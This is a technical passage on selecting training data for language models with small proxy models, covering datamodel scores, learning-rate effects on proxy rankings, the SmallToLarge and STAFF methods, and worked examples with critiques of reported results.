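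τ(z) = φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ

averaged over the trained models. Without the middle term, this would be the product of gradients that gives the simplest influence score. The middle term reduces the weight of gradient directions that many training examples share.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how accurate the weights are. The researcher trains models on several random subsets and calculates the rank correlation between their actual and predicted losses on z. Suppose the constant is 2.00 and four training examples have weights of −0.30 (A), −0.10 (B), 0 (C) and +0.05 (D).

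| Training subset | Predicted loss | Actual loss | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.60 | 1.70 | 1 | 2 |
| A and D | 1.75 | 1.65 | 2 | 1 |
| B and C | 1.90 | 1.95 | 3 | 4 |
| C and D | 2.05 | 1.90 | 4 | 3 |

The predictions separate the good subsets from the bad ones but get the order within each pair wrong, so the LDS is 0.6. A perfect datamodel would score 1, and a useless one would score 0.

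To test transfer between sizes, Khaddaj and colleagues calculated weights with a small network and used them to predict the losses of the largest one. They did this only with image classifiers. On ImageNet, the largest network's own weights had an LDS of 0.21, and weights from proxies 1,000 times smaller had an LDS of 0.19. On CIFAR-10, the score fell sharply only for proxies more than 1,000 times smaller.

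### What a score of 0.2 means

Using proxies reduced accuracy only slightly, but accuracy was already low. If predictions and losses follow a bell-shaped pattern, weights with an LDS of 0.21 would correctly pick the better of two random subsets about 57% of the time, and weights with an LDS of 0.19 about 56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Khaddaj and colleagues attribute the low scores to weak estimation methods and to randomness in training. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, show how the two combine. If f is the actual loss after training on a given subset and f̂ is the prediction, then

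average of (f̂ − f)² = (f̂ − average f)² + variance of f

A better method can reduce the first term. The second comes from things like the random starting parameters, and no choice of weights can remove it.

Ilyas and Engstrom eliminated the second term by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data. They then worked backwards through every training step to calculate exactly how the final loss would respond to a small change in each example's weight. When they removed random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10, this method had an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the older methods. For a 2-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on instructions, it had an LDS of 0.97, while the older methods did no better than guessing. These tests had no training randomness, so randomness cannot explain why the older methods, which include TRAK, scored so low.

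The small drop on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that small and large models benefit from the same examples, because a real difference could easily go unnoticed with estimates this inaccurate. Khaddaj and colleagues acknowledge that better estimators might show a different relationship between proxy size and accuracy. Neither they nor Ilyas and Engstrom compare exact influence scores across model sizes. The exact method takes three to five times as much compute as training for each quantity it predicts, although one such quantity could be the average loss on a whole target task.

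Even exact scores measure the effect of only small changes to the training data. Ilyas and Engstrom's predictions became less accurate when they removed 20% of the data instead of 1%, and selection methods often discard 90%.

Luo, Wang and colleagues found in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) that influence rankings can be a poor guide to dropping or reweighting fine-tuning data. For each of four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they ranked the fine-tuning examples by their estimated influence on the model's tendency to decline unanswerable questions. Deleting 2.5% of the data from one end of the ranking, or doubling its weight, had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Each ranking was made for the model it was tested on, so a more faithful proxy would not have helped. Rewriting the answers in the selected examples changed the model's behaviour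 much more than rewriting those in randomly chosen examples, so the rankings did contain some information.

### Agreement on single training examples

Khaddaj and colleagues directly compared training-data scores from language models of three sizes. Using three trained models of each size, they scored 80 million passages, or 160 billion tokens, for their effect on LAMBADA and on SQuAD. The table gives the rank correlation with the 760M model's scores. The compute figures follow from the operation counts in their appendix.

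| Scoring model | Compute to train it, relative to 760M | Compute to train it and score the pool, relative to 760M | Agreement, LAMBADA | Agreement, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 3% | 16% | 0.16 | 0.054 |
| 350M | 23% | 45% | 0.28 | 0.089 |

These correlations are far below those for average loss. The 760M model was to be trained on about 9% of the pool. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.16 means that only about 15% of the passages selected using the 125M model would also be selected using the 760M model, compared with 9% by chance. For SQuAD, the overlap would be about 11%.

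Noise probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Khaddaj and colleagues do not report how well two separate sets of scores from models of the same size agree, which would show how much of the disagreement is due to size. Their results for image networks on CIFAR-10 do suggest that noise matters. Scores from the two widest networks had a correlation of 0.70, while those from the two narrowest had a correlation of only 0.26, though one network in each pair was twice as wide as the other. The narrow networks' scores were therefore unreliable even as a guide to a network of similar size.

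Some of the disagreement may be real. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites earlier work in which influence estimates for larger models identified examples more abstractly related to the test text. A small model might then give higher scores to passages that share words with a test question, while a large one gives higher scores to passages that share the question's grammar or reasoning.

### Selecting data for the 760M model

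Khaddaj and colleagues then used the scores to select training data. Following *DsDm*, they averaged each passage's weights over sample questions from the target task and kept the passages with the lowest averages, since these should reduce the loss most. They pretrained a new 760M model on each selection and another on randomly chosen data as a baseline, then tested all the models on other questions from the same task.

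Whichever model scored the data, the selected data gave much better accuracy than random data on both tasks. The benefit did not drop until the proxy's training compute fell to about a quarter of the target's, roughly the level of the 350M model, so the 125M proxy selected somewhat less useful data.

A proxy can succeed here even if it disagrees with the target about most passages, because many different subsets may be about equally good. The passages that the three models rated most helpful for SQuAD included a question-and-answer session, a quiz and a list of residents' questions to a city council. The models may agree that text in this form helps with a question-answering test but disagree about which passages are best. The pattern is inconsistent, though, since a second sample from the 760M model's list contained no such text. Errors in individual scores also matter less when the selection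 contains over seven million passages, because they have more room to cancel out than in a fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples.

The experiment did not save compute for the 760M target model. By the appendix's figures, scoring with three 125M models took about 19 times as much compute as training the target on the selected data. Calculating gradients for the whole pool took far more compute than training the scoring models. Only a much larger target, or several targets using the same scores, would justify the compute used for scoring.

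### Rankings that change with the learning rate

Khaddaj and colleagues do not describe tuning the training settings, or hyperparameters, separately for each dataset. In practice, developers usually tune them to suit the dataset they have chosen. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that a proxy should therefore predict which dataset will be best after this tuning.

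Small changes in training settings can reverse a proxy's conclusion. One test compared 125M-parameter models trained on DCLM, a large set of filtered web pages, and on a version of it with stricter removal of repetitive text. The original version gave a lower loss and better benchmark results at one learning rate (the step size), but the stricter version did better on both at a slightly higher rate.

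Wang and colleagues' main experiment compared 23 pretraining datasets that differed in sources, quality filters or removal of repeated text. The proxies had 70 to 125 million parameters, and the targets had 774 million and 1 billion. For the targets, they searched over six learning rates, four batch sizes (the number of sequences per training step) and three strengths of weight decay, and used the best result for each dataset. The whole project required more than 20,000 training runs.

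With standard learning rates, the proxies' rankings of the datasets correlated below 0.75 with the tuned 774M model's ranking. On many individual test domains and benchmarks, the correlation was close to zero or negative. A team that relied on a proxy's top few choices could end up with a validation loss (the loss on held-out text) more than 0.25 higher than with the best dataset. When Wang and colleagues lowered the proxies' learning rate well below the standard, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three proxies.

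They recommend a learning rate 10 to 100 times below the usual one, or about 0.00001 to 0.000001 for language model pretraining. Much smaller values cause rounding errors. Such a rate is far too low to train a good model, but the HellaSwag results showed that a proxy doesn't need to be good at the task to rank datasets.

### Why smaller steps help

Consider a single training step. Let a be the product of the validation gradient and the training gradient, and let b measure how sharply the validation loss curves in the direction of the step. Then

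change in validation loss ≈ −ηa + η²b/2

The first term is the gradient influence score, applied to a whole dataset. The second is a penalty for taking too large a step. It contains η², so it shrinks much faster than the first term as the learning rate falls. In an invented example, dataset A has a = 2 and b = 20, and dataset B has a = 1 and b = 8.

| Learning rate | Change in loss with A | Change in loss with B | Better dataset |
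|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.019 | −0.0096 | A |
| 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.06 | A |
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.04 | B |

Dataset A moves the model in a better direction, but large steps overshoot. A developer who ran the proxy only at the highest learning rate would therefore reject A. A developer who tuned the learning rate for each dataset would choose A, because it can lower the loss by up to 0.10, compared with about 0.06 for B.

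The first term also transfers well between model sizes. Wang and colleagues summed it over the first 2,000 steps for a 125M and a 774M model. At small learning rates, the two models' dataset rankings by this sum correlated above 0.98. Even at learning rates where the proxy's actual loss correlated below 0.4 with the tuned target's results, the proxy's sum still correlated with them at about 0.88. Those proxy runs contained useful information about the datasets, but the effects of large steps obscured it in the final loss.

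This explains why small steps make proxies agree with each other, but it is a weaker explanation of why such proxies predict a *tuned* large model, which itself trains with large steps. Tuning presumably limits overshooting on each dataset, so the first term matters most for the large model too. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for very wide networks in which only the last layer learns, but for ordinary language models the evidence is experimental.

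With a low learning rate, results vary less between random seeds, so the developer needs fewer repeated runs. The ranking also emerges early, with a correlation above 0.95 after about 27% of the training steps in one test. Batch size and weight decay mattered less than the learning rate. When the learning rate was low, correlations stayed above 0.90 across the values of both that Wang and colleagues tried.

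These experiments compare whole datasets, and each pretraining run makes a single pass over its data. In fine-tuning, models often see the same examples several times, and Wang and colleagues leave training over several epochs to future work. Training the proxy in tiny steps also works better for estimating influence than for scoring memorization, because such a proxy memorizes very little. A counterfactual memorization score calculated from it would be close to zero for almost every example.

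## SmallToLarge: selecting by a small model's loss history

*SmallToLarge (S2L)* (Yang, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) records how a small model's loss on each example changes during fine-tuning, whereas most of the methods so far reduce each example to a single number. It then groups examples with similar loss histories and draws about equally from every group, without ranking the examples.

### The algorithm

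The developer fine-tunes the proxy on the candidate pool and, at regular checkpoints, runs it over the whole pool and stores every example's loss. The stored losses form the example's loss trajectory:

Lᵢ = [loss on i at checkpoint 1, loss on i at checkpoint 2, …, loss on i at checkpoint T]

Yang and colleagues used Pythia-70M as the proxy and recorded each example's loss every 500 training steps. They trained it for three epochs on 262,040 examples with a batch size of 128, which gives about 12 losses per example.

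K-means clustering then sorts the trajectories into K groups by repeatedly assigning each trajectory to the nearest of K centres and moving each centre to the average of its assigned trajectories. The experiments used 100 clusters and 20 rounds. If the pool combines several datasets, each dataset is clustered separately.

The last step fills the budget by going through the clusters from smallest to largest. Each cluster's quota is the number of examples still needed divided by the number of clusters left, including the current one. If a cluster is no larger than its quota, the method selects every example in it and spreads the unused quota over the remaining clusters. Otherwise, it selects a random sample the size of the quota.

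Here are six invented examples with three checkpoints and three clusters.

| Example | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Average | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.83 | fast |
| B | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.90 | fast |
| C | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.83 | fast |
| D | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.60 | slow |
| E | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.60 | slow |
| F | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.60 | barely learned |

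With a budget of three, every quota is 1, so S2L selects F, either D or E, and one of A, B and C. With a budget of five, the first quota is 5/3, but F is the only example in its cluster, so S2L selects it and has four places left. The next quota is 4/2 = 2, so S2L selects both D and E, then fills the last two places from the fast cluster.

Cumulative sample loss could not separate D, E and F because their averages are equal. Their loss trajectories show that the proxy eventually learned D and E but hardly learned F.

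Exact copies always have identical trajectories, so the 400 licence headers in the earlier example would share a cluster and supply few of the selected examples. The lone Faroese answer would probably be selected if it landed in a small cluster, but so would a garbled answer, because S2L doesn't check quality. In the toy case, S2L always selects F, whether F teaches a rare skill or contains nonsense.

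### The gradient argument

Yang and colleagues justify the method with a theorem that examples with similar proxy trajectories have similar gradients on the target model. If so, one member of a cluster could stand in for the others. For examples i and j, the theorem gives

‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖ ≤ (2ε′ + 2CD²) / d, with ε′ = ε + 2δ

Here ε is the distance between the two proxy trajectories, and δ bounds the distance between an example's trajectories on the proxy and on the target. C bounds the curvature of the loss, D bounds how far fine-tuning moves the parameters, and d is the minimum distance between two parameter settings that the proof compares.

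The proof starts from the fact that if two losses stay close throughout training, they must change by similar amounts between any two parameter settings along the way. To a first approximation, a change in loss is the gradient multiplied by the movement of the parameters. The two gradients must therefore be similar along the direction of movement. The proof then concludes that they are similar in every direction, which does not follow.

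Two examples can have identical loss histories but conflicting gradients, as a classifier with two parameters shows. Let the loss be log(1 + e^(−w·h)), with starting parameters w = (1, 0) and two examples with features h of (1, 2) and (1, −2). Both losses start at 0.31, and the gradients are (−0.27, −0.54) and (−0.27, 0.54). When the classifier trains on both examples together, the second entries cancel and only the first parameter changes, so the two losses stay identical at every checkpoint. But the dot product of the gradients is −0.22, so a small step on one example alone would raise the loss on the other. If only one example were kept, training would also change the second parameter, which stays fixed when both are used.

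The bound is also loose. Both parameter settings lie within D of the starting point, so d can't exceed 2D, and the bound never falls below CD even for identical trajectories. It is informative only if fine-tuning moves the parameters very little or the loss has little curvature.

The assumption that δ is small rests on earlier work about model size. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) compared pretraining runs of OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. It found that models of different sizes were improving most on similar tokens when they had the same perplexity. However, a large model usually reaches a given perplexity in fewer steps, so its losses at a given step can still differ from a small model's. The study also found that all the models first learned to assign higher probability to grammatical but false text, and only the larger ones later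 learned to lower it.

S2L can work even if an example's loss trajectory differs between the small and large models, as long as examples with similar trajectories on the small model also have similar trajectories on the large one. Yang and colleagues show clusters from Pythia-70M that met this condition on Pythia-2.8B, including some where the shape of the curve differed between the two models.

A second result says that training on the selected subset ends near the optimum for the full data. Its error term is

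ξ = K × [r_min Δ + (r_max − r_min) g_max]

where r_min and r_max are the sizes of the smallest and largest clusters, Δ is the bound from the theorem, and g_max is the length of the largest gradient. For the toy pool, ξ is 3Δ + 6g_max. But six gradients can never add up to more than 6g_max, so the guarantee allows an error as large as the whole gradient.

The error term is large because drawing equally from clusters of unequal size changes the mix of the data. Yang and colleagues give a separate reason for drawing equally, which is that the test questions may have a different mix from the pool. This better explains cases where the subset beats the full data, since a perfect approximation of full-data training could only match it.

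### Results on mathematics and radiology reports

The main experiments in 2024 used MathInstruct, a collection of 262,040 mathematics problems with solutions written as explanations or short programs. Yang and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models on six sets of questions. With Pythia-410M as the target, training on 30,000 examples selected by S2L, or 11% of the pool, gave higher average accuracy than training on the full pool. With 30,000 examples, S2L led the next best method by 4.7 points, and none of the other selection methods beat random choice. With 100,000 examples, S2L led by 2.4 points.

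These runs didn't reduce the compute used to train the target model. Every model trained for as many steps as three epochs on the full pool, so training on the 30,000 examples meant going through them about 26 times. The result shows that a small set can replace a large one if the developer repeats it, which saves storage and perhaps the labour of writing solutions.

The next table gives percent accuracy for Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from a different family. Each subset contains 50,000 examples, and the number of training steps is again the same as for the full data. MATH is a set of competition problems. "High learnability" keeps the examples whose loss falls most during fine-tuning, and "facility locations" picks a subset so that every example in the pool is close to one in the subset.

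| Fine-tuning data | Average of six tests | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5 | 16.1 |
| High learnability | 48.7 | 25.2 |
| Middle perplexity | 52.5 | 29.5 |
| Random | 54.1 | 30.1 |
| Least confidence | 54.3 | 24.7 |
| Facility locations | 54.5 | 31.3 |
| S2L | 57.3 | 32.6 |
| Full pool | 57.7 | 32.6 |

S2L came within half a point of full-data training using 19% of the examples and a proxy nearly 40 times smaller than the target model. The paper's text describes the MATH result as better than full-data training, but its table shows a tie.

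In a second setting, larger target models were trained on half the pool for the same number of epochs, so they took half as many training steps as with the full pool. Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, averaged 65.4% accuracy with the half S2L selected and 65.2% with the full pool. Llama-2-7B averaged 48.2% with the selected half and 50.4% with the full pool. It did worse overall because of one test, on simultaneous equations, where its accuracy fell from 50.2% to 31.9%. On the other five tests, it averaged about a point higher with the selected half. Yang and colleagues don't report results for a randomly chosen half with these two models, so it's unclear how much of the result depended on the selection.

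Selecting data with a 70M proxy takes about 2% as much compute as fine-tuning a 7B target on the full pool, and about 40% as much for a 410M target. By the earlier rule of thumb, training the proxy for three epochs takes 18 operations per parameter per token, and the 12 passes over the pool to record losses take another 24.

The second domain was radiology, where Pythia-1B was trained on MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records, to condense the findings in a report into the short "impression" that a clinician reads first. With 30,000 of the 61,500 reports, S2L matched the full data on BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, and beat it on two other measures of similarity to the doctor's summary. A random 30,000 did worse than the full data on all three. None of these measures directly tests whether a summary is medically correct.

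### Trajectory length and choice of proxy

Yang and colleagues varied SmallToLarge's settings with Pythia-410M on MathInstruct. Longer loss trajectories helped slightly on some tests. Four checkpoints worked about equally well whether they came from early, middle or late training, but closely spaced checkpoints worked better than widely spaced ones. The method also worked when they trained the proxy on only 100,000 of the examples and recorded losses for all of them.

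Two other proxies, Pythia-160M and GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, selected about equally useful data. This suggests that the proxy need not come from the target's family, but the two are too similar in size to show much about the effect of proxy size. A better test would also use the target itself as the proxy and measure how much accuracy is lost by using the small model instead.

Two choices may have favoured S2L. Yang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by average accuracy on the evaluation sets, although they also gave most of the competing methods the better of two reference checkpoints. And because they clustered each source dataset separately, some of the gain may have come from balancing the sources. Their random baseline kept the pool's original mix, so comparing S2L with it can't separate the effect of balancing from the effect of selecting by loss history.

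Adding checkpoints to the trajectory can make selection worse. In *Data Selection for Fine-tuning Vision Language Models via Cross Modal Alignment Trajectories* (2025), Naharas, Nguyen and colleagues adapted the approach to models that answer questions about images, replacing the loss with a measure of how strongly the text attends to the image. With a 2B proxy, a 7B target and 10% of the data, using seven checkpoints kept 95.4% of full-data performance. Using one checkpoint lowered this by about two points, and using eleven lowered it to 94.1%. With half the data, the target matched full-data performance, and the whole procedure, including selection, ran 1.2 times faster than fine-tuning on all the data. They did not compare their method with S2L.

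S2L did less well in an independent test on general instruction data. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, assembled 1.03 million pairs of instructions and answers, with several answers to each of about 350,000 instructions. They selected about 350,000 pairs and fine-tuned on them for one epoch. The table gives the average benchmark score.

| Target | Proxy for S2L | One random answer per instruction | S2L | All pairs |
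|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | 32.8 | 31.7 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 46.1 | 44.7 | 44.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B | 28.1 | 29.6 | 29.9 |

S2L beat random selection only when the target model served as its own proxy. This might mean that the small proxies lost useful information, but three models from three families can't establish that. The random baseline was also unusually strong because it covered every instruction, while S2L could apparently select several answers to one instruction and none to another.

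### Representation or selection rule

S2L represents each example by its losses and selects examples by drawing evenly from clusters. In *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning*, Du, Song and colleagues (2025) tested the choice of representation and the choice of selection rule separately. They combined three representations (loss trajectories, the model's internal hidden states, and gradients) with three selection rules: S2L's, one that favoured difficult examples, and one that favoured examples close to a validation set. The tasks were detecting hate speech, resolving ambiguous pronouns and summarizing dialogues, and the study took more than 1,200 training runs.

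The representation usually affected which examples were selected more than the selection rule did. On the hate speech data, each method kept 30% of the examples, so two unrelated selections would share about 30% of their members. Selections made by two different rules using gradients shared 79%, while selections made by the same difficulty rule using gradients and hidden states shared only 26%. S2L's rule was the least sensitive to the representation, probably because it draws examples from every region whatever the clusters look like.

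Du and colleagues also analyzed what each representation can distinguish in a simple two-class classifier. The loss reflects an example's distance from the boundary between the classes, which hidden states alone do not show. Unlike the gradient, the loss contains no information about the label, so two examples from opposite classes can have the same loss and be put in the same cluster.

The loss is also most sensitive where the model does worst. Clustering by loss therefore splits the hard examples into many clusters and the easy ones into few, so drawing equally from each cluster selects many hard examples. Du and colleagues warn that this could destabilize training.

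In the performance tests, methods based on gradients did well on most tasks, while those based on hidden states did no better than random choice, even after fine-tuning. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues observed that clusters from Pythia-70M's losses matched mathematical topics better than clusters from a fine-tuned Phi-2's hidden states. No selection rule was best everywhere, and many methods did worse than random choice outside the setting they were designed for.

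The theory places loss trajectories, which S2L uses, between hidden states and gradients. Loss trajectories are also far easier to compute than projected gradients, since the projection could take over ten times as long as training. But Du and colleagues used the same model for scoring and final training, so their results apply to S2L's components, not to its transfer from a small model to a large one.

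### Loss histories and memorization

As with the other measures of learning speed, a later fall in an example's loss suggests a higher counterfactual memorization score. If the loss never falls, the model has not memorized the example.

The final loss alone would not distinguish the first two cases. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (Pollock, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) used the spread of each image's losses over training to find the images whose presence in the training set an attacker could most easily detect. Of the 250 CIFAR-10 images with the widest spread, 92% were vulnerable to a strong attack. This method, like the other stand-ins from image classification, depends on training for enough epochs to fit the unusual examples.

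Verbatim memorization fits the three shapes less well. Borkar and colleagues sorted fine-tuning sequences into four categories: those with a starting loss below 0.1, and those whose loss fell more, about as much, or less after one training step than that of sequences with a similar starting loss. They found memorized sequences in all four. In pretraining, *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* found that the losses of memorized and ordinary sequences both levelled off around step 5,000. An S2L cluster may therefore mix text that the target model will reproduce verbatim with text that it won't.

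A trajectory also doesn't include the loss the model would have had without the example, which the counterfactual comparison requires. The proxy that was trained on 100,000 examples partly provides this loss. It never trained on the other 162,000, so any fall in their loss must come from what it learned from other data. S2L still worked in that test, which suggests that it depends mainly on how examples resemble one another and little on whether the proxy has memorized them.

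Those left-out examples could also reveal overfitting. When Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned at high learning rates, perplexity on the training problems kept falling while perplexity on unseen problems fell and then rose. Trajectories recorded only on training examples would show steady improvement.

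## STAFF: scoring with a small model and checking on the large one

S2L never uses the target model to select data. *STAFF* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) also scores the candidate pool with a small model, but then checks a sample of the scores on the target. The idea comes from speculative decoding, in which a small language model drafts the next few tokens and a large one checks them all at once. The large model keeps the tokens that pass and replaces the first one that fails, which speeds up generation without relying on the small model's predictions alone.

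### How STAFF selects examples

The developer fine-tunes a smaller model from the target's family on the whole pool, for three epochs in the main experiments. Each example d then gets an "effort score", the length of its gradient on the fine-tuned proxy:

S(d) = ‖gradient of the loss on d‖

The gradient covers only the parameters that fine-tuning adjusts. Zhang and colleagues use LoRA, a method that freezes the original model and trains a small number of added parameters. The score measures how strongly the example would still change the model, and its square is proportional to the simplest form of self-influence. But the score approximates counterfactual memorization poorly, because the proxy has already trained on the example. Once a model has memorized an example, the loss and gradient are both close to zero, so a high score means the proxy has not yet learned the example.

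STAFF next divides the range of scores into 50 regions of equal width, as in stratified sampling. High scores are rare, so the upper regions contain few examples and the lower ones many. Starting with the smallest region, STAFF draws up to ten examples at random and computes their effort scores on the target model, which has not been fine-tuned. It then takes the ratio

V = sum of the target's scores / sum of the proxy's scores

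over those examples. A ratio above 1 suggests that the region is harder for the target than the proxy's scores imply. The region's quota is

quota = V × (places still to fill) / (regions left, including this one)

rounded down. STAFF fills the quota at random from the region, or takes the whole region if it is smaller than the quota. With 50 regions, the check covers at most 500 examples, about 0.4% of the largest training set in the experiments.

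Suppose the pool holds 1,000 examples in three regions, the budget is 100 examples, and the proxy underrates the middle region.

| Region | Examples | Average proxy score | Average target score | V | Quota without the check | Quota with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 33 | 33 |
| Middle | 160 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 33 | 50 |
| Easy | 800 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 34 | 17 |

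After the hard region's examples are chosen, 67 places remain for the other two regions. The middle region gets 1.5 times an even share, 1.5 × 67/2, or about 50. The extra places come out of the easy region's share, leaving it with 17 examples.

The formula works only if the two models' scores are on the same scale. If V were 2 in every region, STAFF would select all 40 hard examples, 60 from the middle region and none of the easy ones, even though both models' scores ranked the regions in the same order of difficulty. The formula can also miss the budget, because nothing corrects for the last region's ratio. With a V of 1.2 in the easy region, STAFF would select 103 examples.

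Zhang and colleagues normalize the scores, but the ratio still compares a fine-tuned proxy with an untuned target. A region that the proxy learned easily during fine-tuning could get a high ratio because the target has not had the same training, rather than because the region is harder for the target to learn.

### Which errors the check can correct

The check corrects errors that affect a whole region, like the one in the middle region above. It cannot reorder examples within a region or move a misplaced example to another region. Suppose the target would score one of the 800 easy examples 0.9. That example has about a 2% chance of selection, compared with about 80% if the proxy had placed it in the hard region. The check would probably not sample it. If it did, V would rise to 1.35 and the easy region would get a few more places, but STAFF would still fill them at random.

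Checking more examples therefore has limited value. In a translation test with 90% of the data removed, the target reached 54.7 on Rouge-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, when STAFF checked one example per region. It reached 55.9 with ten per region and 56.2 when STAFF checked every example. In that last case, the target had scored the entire pool, but STAFF used only each region's average score.

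Ranking the examples within each region might not help much anyway. Pandia and colleagues grouped examples with similar content and tried taking the one with the highest perplexity from each group instead of a random one. This brought no noticeable gain and sometimes hurt results when they kept little of the data.

### Results on three tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested three target models, each with a proxy from the same family: Gemma-7b with Gemma-2b, Llama-2-13b with Llama-2-7b, and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo with Mistral-7B. The tasks were biomedical instructions (BioInstruct, 25,005 examples), dialogue summaries (DialogSum, 13,460) and Kazakh-to-English translation (128,649 sentence pairs). They removed 20, 50, 70, 80 or 90% of the training data and repeated each fine-tuning run three times.

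The table gives Rouge-L after 90% pruning. GraNd keeps the examples with the largest gradients. CCS (coverage-centric coreset selection) divides the examples into regions by EL2N and draws equally from each. Both methods score examples with the target model, after fine-tuning it on the full pool.

| Target | Task | Full data | Random | GraNd | CCS | STAFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7b | BioInstruct | 41.8 | 38.5 | 37.8 | 39.3 | 39.4 |
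| Gemma-7b | DialogSum | 49.8 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 47.4 | 48.4 |
| Gemma-7b | Translation | 62.2 | 53.7 | 40.3 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| Llama-2-13b | BioInstruct | 41.7 | 37.9 | 35.2 | 38.5 | 39.8 |
| Llama-2-13b | DialogSum | 49.6 | 45.5 | 44.7 | 47.5 | 48.2 |
| Llama-2-13b | Translation | 62.1 | 52.1 | 35.5 | 53.6 | 54.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo | BioInstruct | 43.2 | 40.2 | 37.8 | 40.6 | 41.2 |
| Mistral-Nemo | DialogSum | 50.3 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 48.7 | 48.9 |
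| Mistral-Nemo | Translation | 65.8 | 58.4 | 44.9 | 59.2 | 60.3 |

STAFF scored highest of the selection methods in all nine settings, but usually by a modest margin. On average, it beat random selection by 2.0 points and CCS by 0.9. After 50% pruning, these leads were 1.3 and 0.4 points. With a tenth of the data, STAFF scored 1.4 to 2.4 points below full-data training on the first two tasks and 5.5 to 7.3 points below it on translation.

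The headline result, an improvement of up to 54.3%, comes from Llama-2-13b on translation, where STAFF scored 54.8 and GraNd 35.5. GraNd was the worst method in that setting, far below random selection. STAFF's improvement was about 5% over random selection and 2% over CCS, the best of the other methods. Zhang and colleagues' introduction nevertheless describes the 54.3% as a gain over "the best baseline method", as does the preprint, *Speculative Coreset Selection for Task-Specific Fine-tuning* (2024). The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) repeats the figure without naming the method STAFF was compared with.

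GraNd's failure also suggests that STAFF's advantage comes mostly from how it samples. Both methods score examples by gradient length, but GraNd keeps only the highest-scoring examples.

The other maximum, a 70.5% reduction in selection time, compares STAFF with D2 Pruning, the slowest method, which also links similar examples in a graph and merges them. For Gemma-7b on translation, D2 Pruning took 11.8 hours and STAFF took 3.5. STAFF took 15 to 60% less time than GraNd, the fastest of the earlier scoring methods, with a median saving of about a third. Random selection takes almost no time.

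### Removing a fifth of the data

Zhang and colleagues also report that training on a subset chosen by STAFF can give better results than training on the full data when 20% is removed. The table gives Rouge-L for each target.

| Target | BioInstruct, full | BioInstruct, 80% | DialogSum, full | DialogSum, 80% | Translation, full | Translation, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7b | 41.8 | 42.0 | 49.8 | 50.0 | 62.2 | 62.4 |
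| Llama-2-13b | 41.7 | 42.2 | 49.6 | 50.0 | 62.1 | 62.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.2 | 43.1 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 65.8 | 65.4 |

The subset did better in six of nine cases, by 0.1 to 0.5 points, and the average difference across all nine was 0.1. Differences this small could easily be noise. The largest, 0.5 points, is the difference between two averages of three runs each, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 between runs.

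BLEU gives somewhat stronger support on BioInstruct, where the subset raised it by 1.0 point for Gemma and 0.8 for Llama. On translation, however, BLEU was slightly lower with the subset for all three models.

The effect also occurs with CCS, although Zhang and colleagues say they did not observe it with methods other than STAFF. On DialogSum with Mistral-Nemo, the CCS subset scored 50.7, higher than both the full data and STAFF's subset.

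The results support the weaker claim that STAFF can remove a fifth of these datasets without a measurable drop in performance. The choice of examples mattered, because removing a fifth at random lowered Rouge-L by 0.9 points on average.

But pruning this lightly does not save compute. Zhang and colleagues give four epochs as their usual setting for fine-tuning. By the earlier rule of thumb, training Gemma-2b for three epochs and computing a gradient for every example takes about 29% as much compute as fine-tuning Gemma-7b on the full data for four epochs. Fine-tuning Gemma-7b on the subset takes another 80%, for a total of about 109%. The other two proxies are more than half the size of their targets, so their totals are higher still. A shorter proxy run would help, and in a test on translation, one epoch of proxy training selected data about as useful as three epochs did.

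### Removing the check or changing the proxy

Zhang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of STAFF with Gemma-7b as the target. The table averages Rouge-L over the five pruning rates.

| Method | BioInstruct | DialogSum | Translation | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAFF | 41.0 | 48.9 | 58.7 | 49.5 |
| Without the check | 40.8 | 48.5 | 58.2 | 49.2 |
| Scores from the untuned target, no proxy | 40.1 | 48.5 | 58.3 | 49.0 |
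| Proxy from another family | 39.2 | 48.1 | 57.8 | 48.4 |
| CCS | 40.7 | 48.3 | 57.7 | 48.9 |
| Random | 39.7 | 46.9 | 57.2 | 47.9 |

The check on the large model accounts for about a quarter of STAFF's advantage over random selection. It helped most on translation with 90% of the data removed, where it added 1.9 points. On the same task with 20% removed, STAFF did 0.5 points better without the check.

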